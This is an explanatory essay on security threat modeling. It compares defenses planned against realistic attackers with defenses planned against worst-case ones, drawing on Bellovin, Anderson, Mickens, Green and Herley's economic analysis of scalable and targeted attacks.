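# Matching Security Defenses to Realistic Adversaries Instead of All-Powerful Ones

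## Threat models and the kinds of attacker they describe

A threat model is a description of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and what those attackers can do. Banks, armies and software companies write theirs down. Most other people use unwritten ones, such as when they decide how good a lock a bicycle needs on a given street. Threat models matter in computer security because every defense costs money, takes time or reduces convenience, and no practical set of defenses stops every possible attack. Whoever protects a system has to choose which attackers to plan for, and that choice determines much of the design.

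### What a threat model contains

A threat model first identifies the asset, the thing worth protecting. On a computer this is usually information (messages, files, contacts) or control of an account. The model then lists the attackers and describes each one's capability, motive and degree of access. Capability covers skill, money, equipment and legal power. Access is how easily the attacker can already reach the asset. An employee with a password has much more access than a stranger on another continent.

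Attackers also differ in how much risk they will take. In *Attack Trees*, an article about diagramming an attacker's options and their costs, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) wrote that someone worried about organized crime has to consider expensive attacks by people willing to go to jail, but can usually ignore bribery and blackmail if the likely attackers are bored graduate students.

In *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for digital privacy, turns these ideas into a worksheet for the public. It asks readers what they want to protect, from whom, how likely an attack is, how bad the consequences would be, how much trouble they will go to, and who their allies are. The question about likelihood separates capability from likelihood. A mobile phone company can access all of a customer's data, but it is unlikely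 to post the data online to embarrass him. EFF then asks readers to write down which threats they will take seriously and which are too rare, too harmless or too difficult to combat. Unlike the other two reasons, difficulty concerns the defender's means, and it doesn't make an attack less likely.

A threat model also records which attacks the designer has decided not to defend against. Eric Rescorla, in *The Internet Threat Model*, part of his book on the web encryption protocols SSL and TLS, treats this as one of a threat model's most important functions. Security measures are worth adding only while they cost less than the losses they are expected to prevent. A designer who cannot make that judgment may reject every design because some risk remains.

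Software teams often use "threat modeling" for a somewhat different exercise. The four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* are what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. These questions start from the system and don't specify an attacker. The dispute over which attackers to plan for concerns the older sense of the term, which includes specifying whom the system is protected from.

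### Secure from whom, and for how long

Schneier argued that "security" has no meaning without answers to "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" A shared family laptop shows why. Suppose its disk is encrypted, everyone in the house knows the one password, and it copies the family's files to an online backup service every night.

A burglar steals a family's laptop while it is switched off. He wants to sell it, and he cannot read the disk because he does not know the password. The family has lost the laptop, but their files remain private and can be restored from the backup.

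A relative staying in the house, or a husband in the middle of a divorce, may know the password and have the laptop to himself for an evening. The encryption does nothing against him because he can unlock the disk with the password, and he needs no technical skill to read the owner's messages. Separate accounts with separate passwords would help here, though they would have made no difference to the burglar.

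Police have legal powers. Officers with a warrant can seize the laptop and send it to a forensic laboratory, and in some countries they can legally demand the password. They may not need the laptop at all if a court orders the backup company to hand over its copy, so the backup that helped the family against the burglar also gives the police a second way to get the data. Whether the laptop is secure depends on which of the three attackers the family faces, even though its settings are the same in each case.

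Attackers' resources and motives also change over time. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave the example of passwords in his 2015 lecture *Thinking Security*. The usual advice on passwords dates from a time when an attacker could be expected to have a handful of computers for guessing them. Attackers later acquired networks of hijacked machines with graphics processors, which made guessing far more effective. A household gadget may interest only vandals and thieves, but if its maker adds a microphone, Bellovin noted, an intelligence agency might want it too.

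### Bellovin's grid of attackers

Three years before that lecture, Bellovin had grown tired of the phrase "advanced persistent threat" (APT), the industry's name for a highly skilled intruder who pursues a chosen victim. He observed that any prominent company that suffered a break-in wanted to blame one. To define the term, *Types of Attack* (Bellovin, 2012) places attackers on a grid, with skill on one axis and how much the attacker cares about the particular victim on the other. Bellovin was unhappy with some of his labels, and the ones below come from the 2015 version.

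| | Will take any victim | Wants this victim |
|---|---|---|
| **High skill** | Opportunistic hacks | Advanced persistent threats |
| **Low skill** | Joy hacks | Targeted attacks |

Joy hackers are novices, such as a teenager who downloads a ready-made attack program and tries it on every machine within reach, without choosing a particular victim. They can do damage, but ordinary precautions generally stop them.

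An opportunistic attacker has more skill than a joy hacker but no more interest in any one victim. This attacker will target anyone profitable and moves on when a target is hard. Bellovin's example is someone who writes a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. If the goal is to send spam, almost any computer will do. Bellovin recommends the standard technical defenses of switching off unneeded services and installing security updates promptly. These work partly because the attacker can choose other victims. They therefore provide relative security, which comes from being harder to attack than other available victims, whereas absolute security depends only on whether this attacker can get in.

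A targeted attacker wants a particular victim and keeps trying. Those in the lower right corner of the grid have no great technical skill and make up for it with research. They typically use spear-phishing, a deceptive message built on knowledge of the recipient. For example, a payroll clerk gets an email, apparently from a director she works with, asking her to change the account that receives his salary. The details can make even an old trick convincing. Updates do little against this, so Bellovin recommends education and process. Requiring staff to phone the person concerned before changing bank details would stop the payroll fraud even if the email fooled the clerk.

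Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, proves that attackers in the upper right corner exist. The best of them are state-level, meaning an intelligence agency or military unit, or a group with comparable money, skill and legal power. They may use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and they supplement computer attacks with what Bellovin calls "burglary, bribery, and blackmail". In 2012 he advised using everything available (updates, education, process) and hoping for luck. By 2015 he said flatly that no high-assurance defense exists.

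The grid is useful because how well a defense works depends on the attacker. A firewall, a filter between an organization's network and the outside, works only if all traffic passes through it, the machines inside follow the same security policy, and everyone inside is trustworthy. Bellovin found that a firewall still does a lot of good against joy hackers, who mostly use old attacks that a filter can recognize. It does less against opportunists, who come in through a partner company's connection or compromise a laptop outside the building. A targeted attacker is often already an insider, and an intelligence agency will find some way inside.

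The two axes leave out motive, among other things. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Who is the Opponent?*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, sorts attackers by motive instead: governments acting for reasons of state, criminals after money, researchers who look for flaws, and people with personal grudges, such as bullies and stalkers. Some attackers also do not fit in a single cell. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, rate adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, and note that many show a mixture of levels. The grid is best used as a prompt for the question that ends Bellovin's post: "who would be likely to target you, and how good are they?"

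### Worst-case and realistic adversaries

A designer can base a threat model on a realistic adversary or a worst-case one. A realistic adversary has the motive, skill, money and access of the people who actually attack the target. The designer assumes that a worst-case adversary will find and use any weakness, whatever resources that takes.

A realistic adversary can be powerful. For a uranium plant it is a foreign intelligence agency, and for a politician's private email it may well be. Even such an agency differs from the worst-case adversary, because it has a budget and priorities and sometimes decides that a target is not worth the trouble. Assuming a worst-case adversary, who never makes that decision, is convenient because the designer only has to look for weaknesses, without guessing at anyone's intentions.

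How far designers can carry the assumption of an all-powerful attacker depends on the size of what they are building. Anderson thinks engineers can design some components, especially cryptography, to resist all reasonable adversaries. He thinks this is much less true of complex systems, which nobody can protect against every threat while keeping them useful and affordable.

Designers can also assume the worst about only one part of a system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, did this in 2003. According to the IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, its standard threat model assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers, and generally assumes that the computers themselves have not been compromised. The IETF made the second assumption because it is extraordinarily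 difficult to protect people whose machine an attacker has taken over, although a good protocol can limit the damage.

### Two ways to get the attacker wrong

The makers of cash machines planned for attackers who never came and overlooked ones who did. In 1992, Anderson advised customers who were suing British banks over withdrawals they said they had not made. For that work, he and his colleagues interviewed former bank employees and criminals and reviewed victims' statements. Anderson concluded in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that equipment designers had assumed thieves would have the expertise of a government signals agency. The designers had built their products to withstand technical attacks on the secrecy of the customer's PIN.

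The thieves turned out to be people such as bank clerks. Anderson estimated that at a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches, employees might steal them about twice every business day. The thieves then used the stolen cards to withdraw money near the victims' homes, which the banks took as a sign that the customers had been careless. Only two of the sophisticated weaknesses he catalogued had led to losses, and he thought those two could just as easily be blamed on poor implementation.

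His findings call for some caution because he was working for the customers' side and a survey like this can count only frauds that somebody noticed. Still, theft by clerks needs no exotic explanation. The first error probably also made the second worse, because many of the products were so complicated that banks rarely used them properly, and their mistakes let ordinary thieves in.

There is more than one way to leave out a real attacker, and Bellovin collected several:

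- One family had defended its home network against opportunists. After the family called the police about a neighbor, he spent weeks cracking their Wi-Fi password, then broke into their computers and tried to frame them for crimes.
- The designers of early American mobile phones knew that someone could copy a phone's identity off the air, but overestimated the cost and skill this would take. Repair technicians did it with test equipment they could buy off the shelf, and criminals wanted the copies in order to avoid wiretaps.
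- The US government had fairly good defenses against outsiders when Manning, an insider, downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables.
- Iran expected serious adversaries at its centrifuge plant and kept the network disconnected from the outside. It had the right enemy in mind and underestimated what that enemy could do.

Planning for an attacker who never comes wastes money, causes inconvenience, and takes attention away from other threats. The defender can mostly foresee the expense and inconvenience, but the mistake is hard to detect afterwards because a defense that nobody tested looks the same as one that worked. Leaving out a real attacker does no harm until the attacker arrives, but the loss may then be large and, for a leaked secret, permanent.

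Bellovin says that insecurity is a cost and "not a state of sin", and that an organization can reasonably omit a defense that costs too much for the threats it faces. But the organization must be very certain it understands what is at risk and who might go after it. Sometimes there is a cheaper option between adopting a defense and omitting it. Anderson thought that organized crime might one day build a machine to search for the banks' cryptographic keys, but that it might well not. He advised the banks and their suppliers to work out how they would react if it did.

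Some practitioners argue that most people should defend against the criminals and acquaintances who actually attack them, and stop worrying about intelligence agencies. Others argue that designers should build a system as if the strongest attacker were already attacking it.

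## The view that ordinary users should ignore intelligence agencies

The humorous essay *This World of Ours* (Mickens, January 2014) makes the case for ignoring intelligence agencies. James Mickens, then a Microsoft researcher, complained that the threat models in academic security papers read like soap operas, full of conspiracies and villains with fantastic powers. He wrote that real threat models are much simpler, because "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad." The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, stands for any state-level attacker. According to Mickens, people targeted by the Mossad will die whatever they do, and everyone else will probably be fine if they pick a good password and don't answer emails from dubious pill sellers.

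A figure in the essay lists three threats to an email account and a remedy for each. The first is a former girlfriend or boyfriend who breaks in and publishes the owner's correspondence with a My Little Pony fan club, and the remedy is strong passwords. The second is organized criminals who break in and send spam in the owner's name. Against them, Mickens recommends strong passwords and common sense, meaning not clicking on Viagra ads that install software to record what the owner types. The third is the Mossad "doing Mossad things" with the account. He suggests magical amulets, or faking one's own death and moving into a submarine, and adds that the Mossad will succeed anyway.

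Schneier reposted the Mossad passage "for your amusement" in *Mickens on Security* (2015), on his blog Schneier on Security. Some readers argued with it as if it were policy, while others took it as a comic rant and told them to find a sense of humor. Among those who argued with it, Evan noted that Schneier had made the same argument at greater length: good practice keeps out the curious and the poorly funded, and the best defense against a rich country's agencies is to be of no interest to them. Daniel thought the essay encouraged passivity.

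The jokes contain four arguments, some better than others. An agency that is blocked from one method of attack will use another. Few people are targets of such an agency. Researchers who study exotic attacks could be making passwords easier to use instead. And many academic designs assume infrastructure and self-discipline that do not exist.

### Whether defense against an agency is futile

The essay imagines the Mossad getting around https, the encrypted connection between a browser and a website, by sending a drone to replace the target's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium, then buying his belongings at the estate sale. Real agencies can also get around encryption, for example by recruiting the target's own technician. Anderson's *Who is the Opponent?* mentions that US agents caught the Mexican drug lord "El Chapo" Guzmán after they had recruited his system administrator.

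But each route costs the agency money. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency can read a man's unencrypted email for $100 but would have to spend $100,000 to break into his phone. If he encrypts his email, an agency that values his secrets at $1 million will break into his phone instead, while one that values them at $5,000 will give up. Defense is futile only if the agency wants the person enough to pay for whatever route he leaves open. That was true of Guzmán, but it is probably not true of most people in whom an agency takes some interest.

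Defense can delay even an attacker who will spend any amount of money. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that Osama bin Laden survived for ten years as the main target of the most advanced attacker in the world, though few people would accept a life in hiding. Evan added that agencies are easier to keep honest when they have to work for each person's data, because their employees are less likely to take it for personal use.

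In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, Schneier (2025) accepts part of the futility argument. He writes that if the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, wants to get into someone's phone, it can, and encryption will not stop it. He still recommends encryption because even the NSA can target only so many people, and encryption protects the rest from mass surveillance.

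A fuller reply came in July 2021, after newspapers reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. These were allegedly targets of Pegasus, phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Some security experts shrugged and said that no security is perfect. The cryptographer Matthew Green answered them in *A case against security nihilism* (Cryptography Engineering, 2021), without mentioning Mickens. He granted that Apple could not stop every such well-funded attacker, but thought it could still make it uneconomical to sell these attacks to dozens of governments.

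Green pointed out that Pegasus could apparently infect a fully updated iPhone through a message that the owner never had to open, because Apple's iMessage processes complicated data from strangers. An attacker could do this from anywhere in the world, whereas redirecting the victim's browser to a malicious site requires some control of the local network, which is hard to get in a foreign country. NSO could afford to serve so many customers because it could replace an attack method cheaply enough whenever investigators exposed one. If Apple rewrote the weak parts of iMessage and got better at detecting intrusions, each method would cost more to develop and be more likely to be detected. Green hoped that only a few very rich governments could then afford such attacks.

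Green was making a forecast, and he allowed that Apple might fail. But he had shifted the decision from users to Apple, which can treat the attack as an expensive engineering problem. A journalist cannot rewrite iMessage, so for her the attack may be as unstoppable as Mickens says.

### Whether people can rule themselves out

A more modest argument is that some attacks are so rare that most people can reasonably ignore them. Mickens applies it to research on attacking pacemakers by radio, joking with a made-up statistic that this should worry only the 0.002% of people who have both a pacemaker and bitter enemies among electronics hobbyists.

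Some people know which group they belong to. 404 Media's *When Your Threat Model Is Being a Moron* contrasts a random person messaging a partner about dinner with the US Secretary of Defense. It is harder to tell for people in between, who may be targets because of someone they know or something they can access. Triana, the widow of the murdered Mexican journalist Javier Valdez, was a target of Pegasus. According to In These Times' *How Israeli Spyware Endangers Activists Across the Globe*, she believes the people behind it were after her husband's sources and calls about his investigations. The Mexican state has never told her why it spied on her. Anderson describes how the British agency GCHQ got into the network of the Belgian phone company Belgacom by targeting three technical staff and taking over their computers. A network technician might well have put himself in the not-Mossad group.

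It can also be hard for users to find out who their adversaries are. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* discusses a paper by Becky Kazansky on threat modeling among activists. Kazansky starts from the premise that it is hard to learn how institutions exploit people's data, which she says takes both expertise and power. An activist who lists her adversaries may therefore leave out the ones she most needs to know about.

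How rarely ordinary users are targeted also depends on how the attacker is organized. Schneier argues that a government which represses from the top can single out only officials and personal enemies of those in power. If it assigned an official to each apartment building, that official would find it worthwhile to read every resident's posts, email and chats. Automated surveillance also makes mistakes, so a person of no interest to anyone may still attract attention.

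A manufacturer can't use this argument the way an individual can. Pixel Envy's *Security Is the Story We Have, Not the Story We Want to Have* cites a statement by Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, to make the point that people are not all similarly vulnerable to attacks like Pegasus. That is fair reassurance for the average customer, but a company with a billion devices in use will have dissidents and government ministers among its customers. Anderson thinks firms such as Microsoft and Google have to worry about every class of attacker, while most individuals need to worry about only some.

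### Attackers who fit neither tier

One reader at Schneier on Security called the choice of the Mossad as an example "a clever trick". Few people imagine that the Mossad is targeting them, so the example makes all capable attackers seem remote. The reader would include the NSA in everyone's threat model, because its bulk surveillance also collects data on people it isn't targeting.

Police and border officers don't fit either tier. They have legal powers that no criminal has, and they use them on people who would never interest a foreign spy. US immigration agents have examined travelers' phones and computers at the border, and Schneier notes that encryption doesn't help if an agent forces the traveler to switch the phone on. A strong password doesn't help either, but travelers can delete sensitive material beforehand or leave the phone at home. These precautions can be risky, since border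 officers have reportedly refused entry to people who carried an obvious burner phone or no phone at all. In *Practical Defenses Against Technofascism*, a talk on defending communities against such agencies, Micah Lee argued that the US immigration service was equipping itself for technological repression that Americans had never faced.

Governments that buy spyware are even harder to classify. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated the hacking of two Egyptians and found that one had been hit with both Pegasus and Predator, a rival product from Cytrox. It also scanned the internet for Predator's servers and found likely customers in Armenia, Egypt, Greece, Indonesia, Madagascar, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Serbia, according to Schneier on Security's *More on NSO Group and Cytrox* (2021). Being careful about links doesn't protect against an attack that needs no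 click. But these customers are not all-powerful either, because they depend on what their supplier can currently break into, and a phone maker can close off some of that access.

Private clients can also buy an intelligence agency's skills. The film producer Harvey Weinstein hired Black Cube, an Israeli investigation firm, to try to stop the *New York Times* from publishing allegations of sexual misconduct against him. Sapir's *Israel's Snowden Moment* describes the firm's staff as largely Mossad alumni. Evan had warned in 2015 that former intelligence employees would sell their techniques and blur the line between the tiers. Anderson expects the tools themselves to reach criminals "sooner or later", so today's Mossad row partly shows what the row above it will later include.

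The mildest row of the figure also has a gap, because it leaves out current partners. A former partner who has to guess a password is a weak attacker, but a current one may already know it, like the husband with the shared laptop, or may have the phone long enough to install spyware. *Threat Models* calls such attackers "intimate threats".

### Whether exotic research crowds out passwords

Mickens wants an automated way to generate passwords that are both strong and memorable. He finds the usual advice to picture a vivid image unhelpful, especially when every website needs a different one. So by his own account, people could not easily follow the remedy in the first two rows of his figure. He compares researchers who neglect the problem to physicists who studied bumblebee flight during the Second World War when they could have been working on radar.

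He assumes that people who study pacemakers would otherwise be improving passwords, but offers no evidence. A commenter on Schneier's blog, Ulf Lorenz, replied that researchers work on what is interesting or feasible and cannot tell in advance what will prove useful. His example was Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and was not invented to make online shopping possible.

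The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway shared much of the complaint but came to the opposite conclusion. In his December 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, he wanted his colleagues to picture their adversary as an intelligence agency with an enormous budget, and to spend their effort on making surveillance more expensive. He also wrote that fashionable theory was drawing money and talented young people away from useful work, and put much of the blame on military funding. He went through the proceedings of CRYPTO, a leading conference, by hand and found that, among papers acknowledging outside funding from American sources, fewer than 15% named the Department of Defense in 2000–2010, against 65% in 2012–2015.

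Mickens and Rogaway both want researchers to work on what matters most. Mickens's opportunity-cost argument therefore does little unless he also shows that resisting spies is futile or that attacks by them are rare. Some work also helps against both criminals and intelligence agencies. Rogaway praises scrypt, a function Colin Percival designed to protect passwords. It deliberately uses a lot of memory as well as time, so an attacker who builds special hardware to guess passwords gains less of an advantage. This makes guessing more expensive for both groups.

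### Designs that expect too much of people

Mickens's argument is stronger when he mocks the assumptions behind academic designs. He criticizes papers that begin by assuming a public key infrastructure, a dependable way to find out which cryptographic key belongs to which person. He likens this to assuming that one can clone dinosaurs and then walk among them without getting eaten. *Threat Model*, by Ian Bicking, quotes an article that makes a similar complaint about the internet's standard assumption of safe computers and a hostile network: "we just happen to have a solution for it."

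A big technology company could run such a system, but Mickens expects hackers who want everything decentralized to object. Users could instead vouch for one another's keys, but trusting a stranger would then require a chain of people who have each vouched for the next. Mickens doubts that ordinary users could manage this, and describes a man on a plane who had spilled an entire soda on his laptop and asked him why it wouldn't work. He is no more hopeful about security labels, which programmers use to mark how a program may use each piece of data. He predicts that programmers will put the same all-purpose label on everything so that the program compiles and they can go home.

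Experts' own habits support Mickens's objection. Rogaway admitted that very few cryptographers used privacy tools such as PGP, Signal or Tor. Yet in the same essay he reported that a billion people were getting encrypted messages through WhatsApp, which had built encryption into an app they already used. This is close to the first option Mickens had listed, in which a technology company runs the system for everyone. His objection is a good one against designs that require effort from users, whichever attacker the designer had in mind.

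It applies to his own remedy for organized criminals. Erik, another commenter on the 2015 post, said his company was already getting deceptive emails tailored to its industry and addressed to almost the right people. Robert Graham went further in a 2019 post on his blog, Errata Security, about mistaken threat models. He argued that nobody can tell a good phishing message from a legitimate one, partly because so many legitimate ones look like phishing. He reproduced a complaint from someone whose university had sent him a genuine email about mandatory training that came from an outside address, had no digital signature, linked to an outside website, and asked for his university password.

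A strong password doesn't protect someone who types it into a criminal's website. Graham would assume that employees will often do this, and would require a second proof of identity at login so that the stolen password isn't enough to get in.

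## The economic case that most possible attacks never happen

Mickens thought that people who aren't targets of an intelligence agency would probably be fine if they picked a good password and ignored dubious email. Many people don't take even these precautions, and most of them are fine too. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain why. They cited a survey by the security company Webroot in which 90% of people used the same password for more than one account, 41% shared passwords with others, and 14% had never changed their banking password. Yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. Such estimates can miss victims who never noticed, but the gap between the share of users with poor password habits and the share hijacked is still large.

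Their explanation is that many attacks that would work on a particular person lose money when a criminal tries them on a large number of people.

### One attacker for every user

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the traditional threat model, in which Alice has something to protect and Mallory has a list of attacks. Mallory is a worst-case adversary who tries each attack until one works or he runs out. Alice therefore has to block every attack on the list, since leaving one gap is as bad as leaving a hundred.

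Herley then asks how an attacker, Mallory, comes to target a particular user, Alice. About two billion people used the internet when Herley was writing. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, there would be a thousand users for each one. Most users therefore cannot have an attacker who studies them and keeps trying until he gets in. Blocking every attack would protect anyone, but it is necessary only for users who do have such an attacker.

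Herley admits that hardly anyone believes partial defense is worthless, but it would be if everyone needed complete defense. In that case, someone who couldn't block every attack might as well do nothing, and she would have no basis for deciding whether to worry more about malware that records her typing or a stranger looking over her shoulder. Experts usually add that protection should be proportional to the asset's value, but Herley finds this too vague to help anyone decide which attacks to ignore.

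There are too few attackers to give everyone individual attention, but one attacker with a suitable program can attack a million people. How many people are worth attacking depends on what each attack costs the attacker and what he gets from it.

### The profit condition

Herley restricts the argument to attackers who want money. Such an attacker can keep going only if

E{G} − C > 0

where G is the gain from an attack, E{G} is the average gain over all the attacks he makes, and C is the average cost of an attack. The average gain includes the attacks that fail and bring in nothing. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

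Suppose an attack costs $20 per target and brings in $1,000 when it works. If it works on only one target in 100, the attacker takes in an average of $10 per target and so loses an average of $10 on each. He will give up, even though some people would have lost $1,000 to him.

Herley argues that online criminals face significant costs, though people often treat these as too small to matter. He reasons that if any attack were really free, criminals would use it on everyone all the time, and there would be much more spam than there is. He also thinks the hard part often comes after the break-in. A thief with a bank password still has to get the money out, and banks reverse most fraudulent transfers when they discover them. So the thief recruits a "money mule", often someone unaware of the crime, to receive the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. The thief can use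 each mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits his income, however many passwords he has.

Other assets were harder still to turn into money. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Buyers paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines. These prices are old, and criminals have since found better ways to make money. One is ransomware, which Herley thought had limited potential and worked best on people without good backups.

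An attack can also do a lot of harm without making a profit. Attackers spent several hours getting into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices, so he lost his files. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't used his email to reach his bank account. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong about this, because anyone trying to make money from the attack would probably have been disappointed.

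### Attacks that scale

Although attacks cost money, most internet users see some every day. These are mainly attacks that cost little more to aim at a million people than at a thousand. Herley calls an attack scalable if

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

where C(N) is the total cost of attacking N users and ≪ means "is much less than". In other words, doubling the number of users adds little to the bill. Mass phishing emails are scalable, and so are worms and web pages that infect visitors' browsers. Florêncio and Herley mention a spam campaign that went to 350 million people.

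The cost of every other kind of attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, which Herley writes as C(N) ∝ N. Examples include looking over people's shoulders, which requires getting close to each person, and writing an email specially for one payroll clerk. Herley had already explained the resulting handicap in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. An attacker who works on victims individually reaches far fewer people than a spammer does, so he needs victims who are worth more than average and must be able to see who they are.

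Herley thinks everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, since they reach everyone. But only a minority of attack types scale, and those that do are easy to notice, so defenders respond and rival criminals join in soon after. Defenders can also stop some attacks from scaling. For example, address space layout randomization loads a program into unpredictable places in memory, so a single ready-made attack no longer works on every machine. A small charge for each email would similarly limit spam.

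### Finding the few people worth attacking

An attacker who has to pay for each target needs to choose well. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would work on that person and bring in more than it cost. The attacker cannot see this directly. He has to guess from things he can see, such as someone's address or job, much as a doctor infers a disease from a test result. Four numbers describe his problem:

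- d is the density of viable targets, meaning their share of the population.
- T is the share of his attacks that must succeed for him to make a profit.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable people he picks.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of non-viable people he picks by mistake.

In a population of N people, he attacks d·tp·N who are viable and (1 − d)·fp·N who are not. The viable ones must make up at least a share T of the total. When d and T are both small, this works out to approximately

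tp/fp ≥ T/d

Suppose that one person in 100,000 is viable (d = 1/100,000) and the attacker needs one success in every ten attacks (T = 1/10). Then T/d is 10,000, so he must be about 10,000 times as likely to pick a given viable person as a given non-viable one. In a country of 200 million people, 2,000 would be viable. If he wanted to rob 20 of them, he could attack only about 180 non-viable people.

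The attacker can usually raise tp/fp by picking only the people who look most promising, but then he misses more of the viable ones. With Herley's example test, he reaches a ratio of 10,000 only by attacking fewer than 1% of viable people. In the country of 200 million, he would skip more than 1,980 people who would have lost money if attacked.

Herley compares this with mammograms, which correctly flag about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of about 14.5. Medicine achieved this with decades of work and millions of examples. An attacker whose test was only that good would succeed about once in 7,000 attempts at the density in Herley's example. The comparison slightly understates the ratio an attacker could reach, because doctors want to catch nearly every cancer, while an attacker can miss most of his potential victims and pick only the most obvious ones.

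The attacker also has to learn to recognize people who are worth attacking. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, describes a catch-22 when victims are rare: the attacker needs many victims to learn how to recognize them, but can't find enough without already knowing how. Criminals who compete for the same victims also have little reason to pool their data, as doctors can.

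How many people escape depends heavily on how good the attacker's test is. Herley compared three hypothetical tests, which could tell a random viable person from a random non-viable one 90%, 95% and 99% of the time. Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and a successful attack brings in ten times what a failed one costs. On Herley's curves, an attacker maximizing profit would reach about 0.2% of viable people with the 90% test, 3.5% with the 95% test, and 32% with the 99% test. A criminal with unusually good information about people, such as a stolen customer file, might do much better than the main example suggests.

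As viable targets become rarer, the number of victims falls more than proportionally. In one of Herley's calculations, reducing the viable share of the population from one in ten to one in 100 reduces the number of people successfully attacked by a factor of 24. If there were 10,000 different attacks, each of which worked on a different one in 10,000 people, everyone would be vulnerable to something. But with the weakest of the three tests and a gain of 20 times the cost, the most profitable strategy would reach fewer than 1% of them.

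Some attackers overcome a low density of victims by getting victims to identify themselves. The scam in Herley's title begins with an email offering a share of an African fortune. Sending it costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a lot of work, because the scammer must keep corresponding with someone who may back out. Mentioning Nigeria puts off most people who would eventually have recognized the scam, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley offered this as an explanation and did not test it by sending different emails. If he is right, attackers can overcome a low density of victims when they have a cheap way to sort likely victims from everyone else.

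### The weakest link and the crowd

Florêncio and Herley agree with the common claim that security is only as strong as its weakest link when an attacker wants one particular person. If he wants Alice's email, he can choose the attack with the best chance of working on her for its cost, so she can't safely neglect any defense.

An attacker who goes after a crowd can't afford to look for each person's weakest point. He chooses one attack and uses it on everyone. In slightly simplified notation, his expected profit from attack k is

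U(k) = (1 − s) · Σ pᵢ(k)·Gᵢ − C(N, k)

Here s is the probability that a service provider, such as a bank, stops the fraud. The probability that user i falls for attack k is pᵢ(k), which decreases as she makes more effort to defend against it. Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from her if he succeeds. Σ sums over all N users he attacks, and C(N, k) is the total cost of attacking them.

Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defense because each user's effort reduces the attacker's total return. If enough people protect themselves against an attack, it stops being profitable, and people who did nothing about it escape as well.

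They illustrate this with a woman who has $100 in the bank and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of those, and that it can find the bank username for 1% of those who remain. The attack then works on one customer in a million. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and on average share the money. Each can expect $1 for researching a million people, rather than the easy $100 the account seemed to offer.

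Florêncio and Herley made up these percentages, and multiplying them assumes that the three things are unrelated. Someone who posts about her dog may also be careless about revealing her username. If exactly the same 1% of customers did all three things, the attack would work on one customer in 100. The example shows how a bad password can be unprofitable to attack, but we can't use it to estimate how safe any real password is.

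The risk of a mistake also depends on how many other people make it. The ten most common passwords in a list leaked from the website RockYou accounted for about 2% of accounts. An attacker can try those ten on everyone without researching anyone, so a popular weak password is much easier to exploit in bulk than an obscure one. A user who relies on being one of many possible targets may lose that protection without changing anything herself, if enough other people adopt her habit or the research becomes easier.

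### Waiting to see what attackers do

The weakest link still matters when an organization has many weaknesses and attackers look for the cheapest way in. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore (2009), models a defender who is uncertain which weakness is easiest to exploit. She can fix weaknesses in advance, or wait to see which one the attacker uses and fix that. The attacker then moves to the next weakest link, and this continues until the remaining attacks cost more than they bring in.

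If an online shop has ten weaknesses that would each cost $10,000 to fix, fixing all of them in advance costs $100,000. But if attackers would exploit only two before the rest became unprofitable, and each break-in would cost the shop $15,000, an owner who waits pays for two break-ins and two repairs, a total of $50,000. Fixing only those two in advance would cost $20,000, but she doesn't know which two they are.

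Böhme and Moore concluded that it can be rational to invest less in security at first, even when effective defenses are available. How much to invest in advance depends on what the defender knows about future attacks and on the extra cost of adding defenses later. If it costs much more to change a system once it is running, waiting becomes less attractive.

The strategy works only if the defender notices attacks and can work out how the attacker got in. The shop's owner will probably notice missing money, but she may never find out that someone has been copying her customers' records. Florêncio and Herley point out that ordinary users can rarely work out how someone hijacked their account. A bank that investigates thousands of frauds is in a much better position to wait and learn than any one of its customers.

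The losses must also be small enough to survive. If each break-in cost the shop $200,000, waiting would cost $420,000 and might put the shop out of business before it could make the second repair.

### Where the argument stops applying

Herley also thinks defenders must judge partly by what has already happened. He would give priority to attacks that clearly succeed, and look for attacks to neglect among those that don't scale. The best candidates for neglect have few viable victims, who are hard to identify and hard to make money from. One he suggests is spying on screens and keyboards from nearby. He guesses that about one target in 100,000 is viable, so an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts would need a true-positive rate 5,000 times the false-positive rate when selecting targets. But he doesn't want people to ignore every attack that takes individual effort. He thinks extra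 defenses are justified where criminals are clearly making money from such attacks, as with some spear-phishing.

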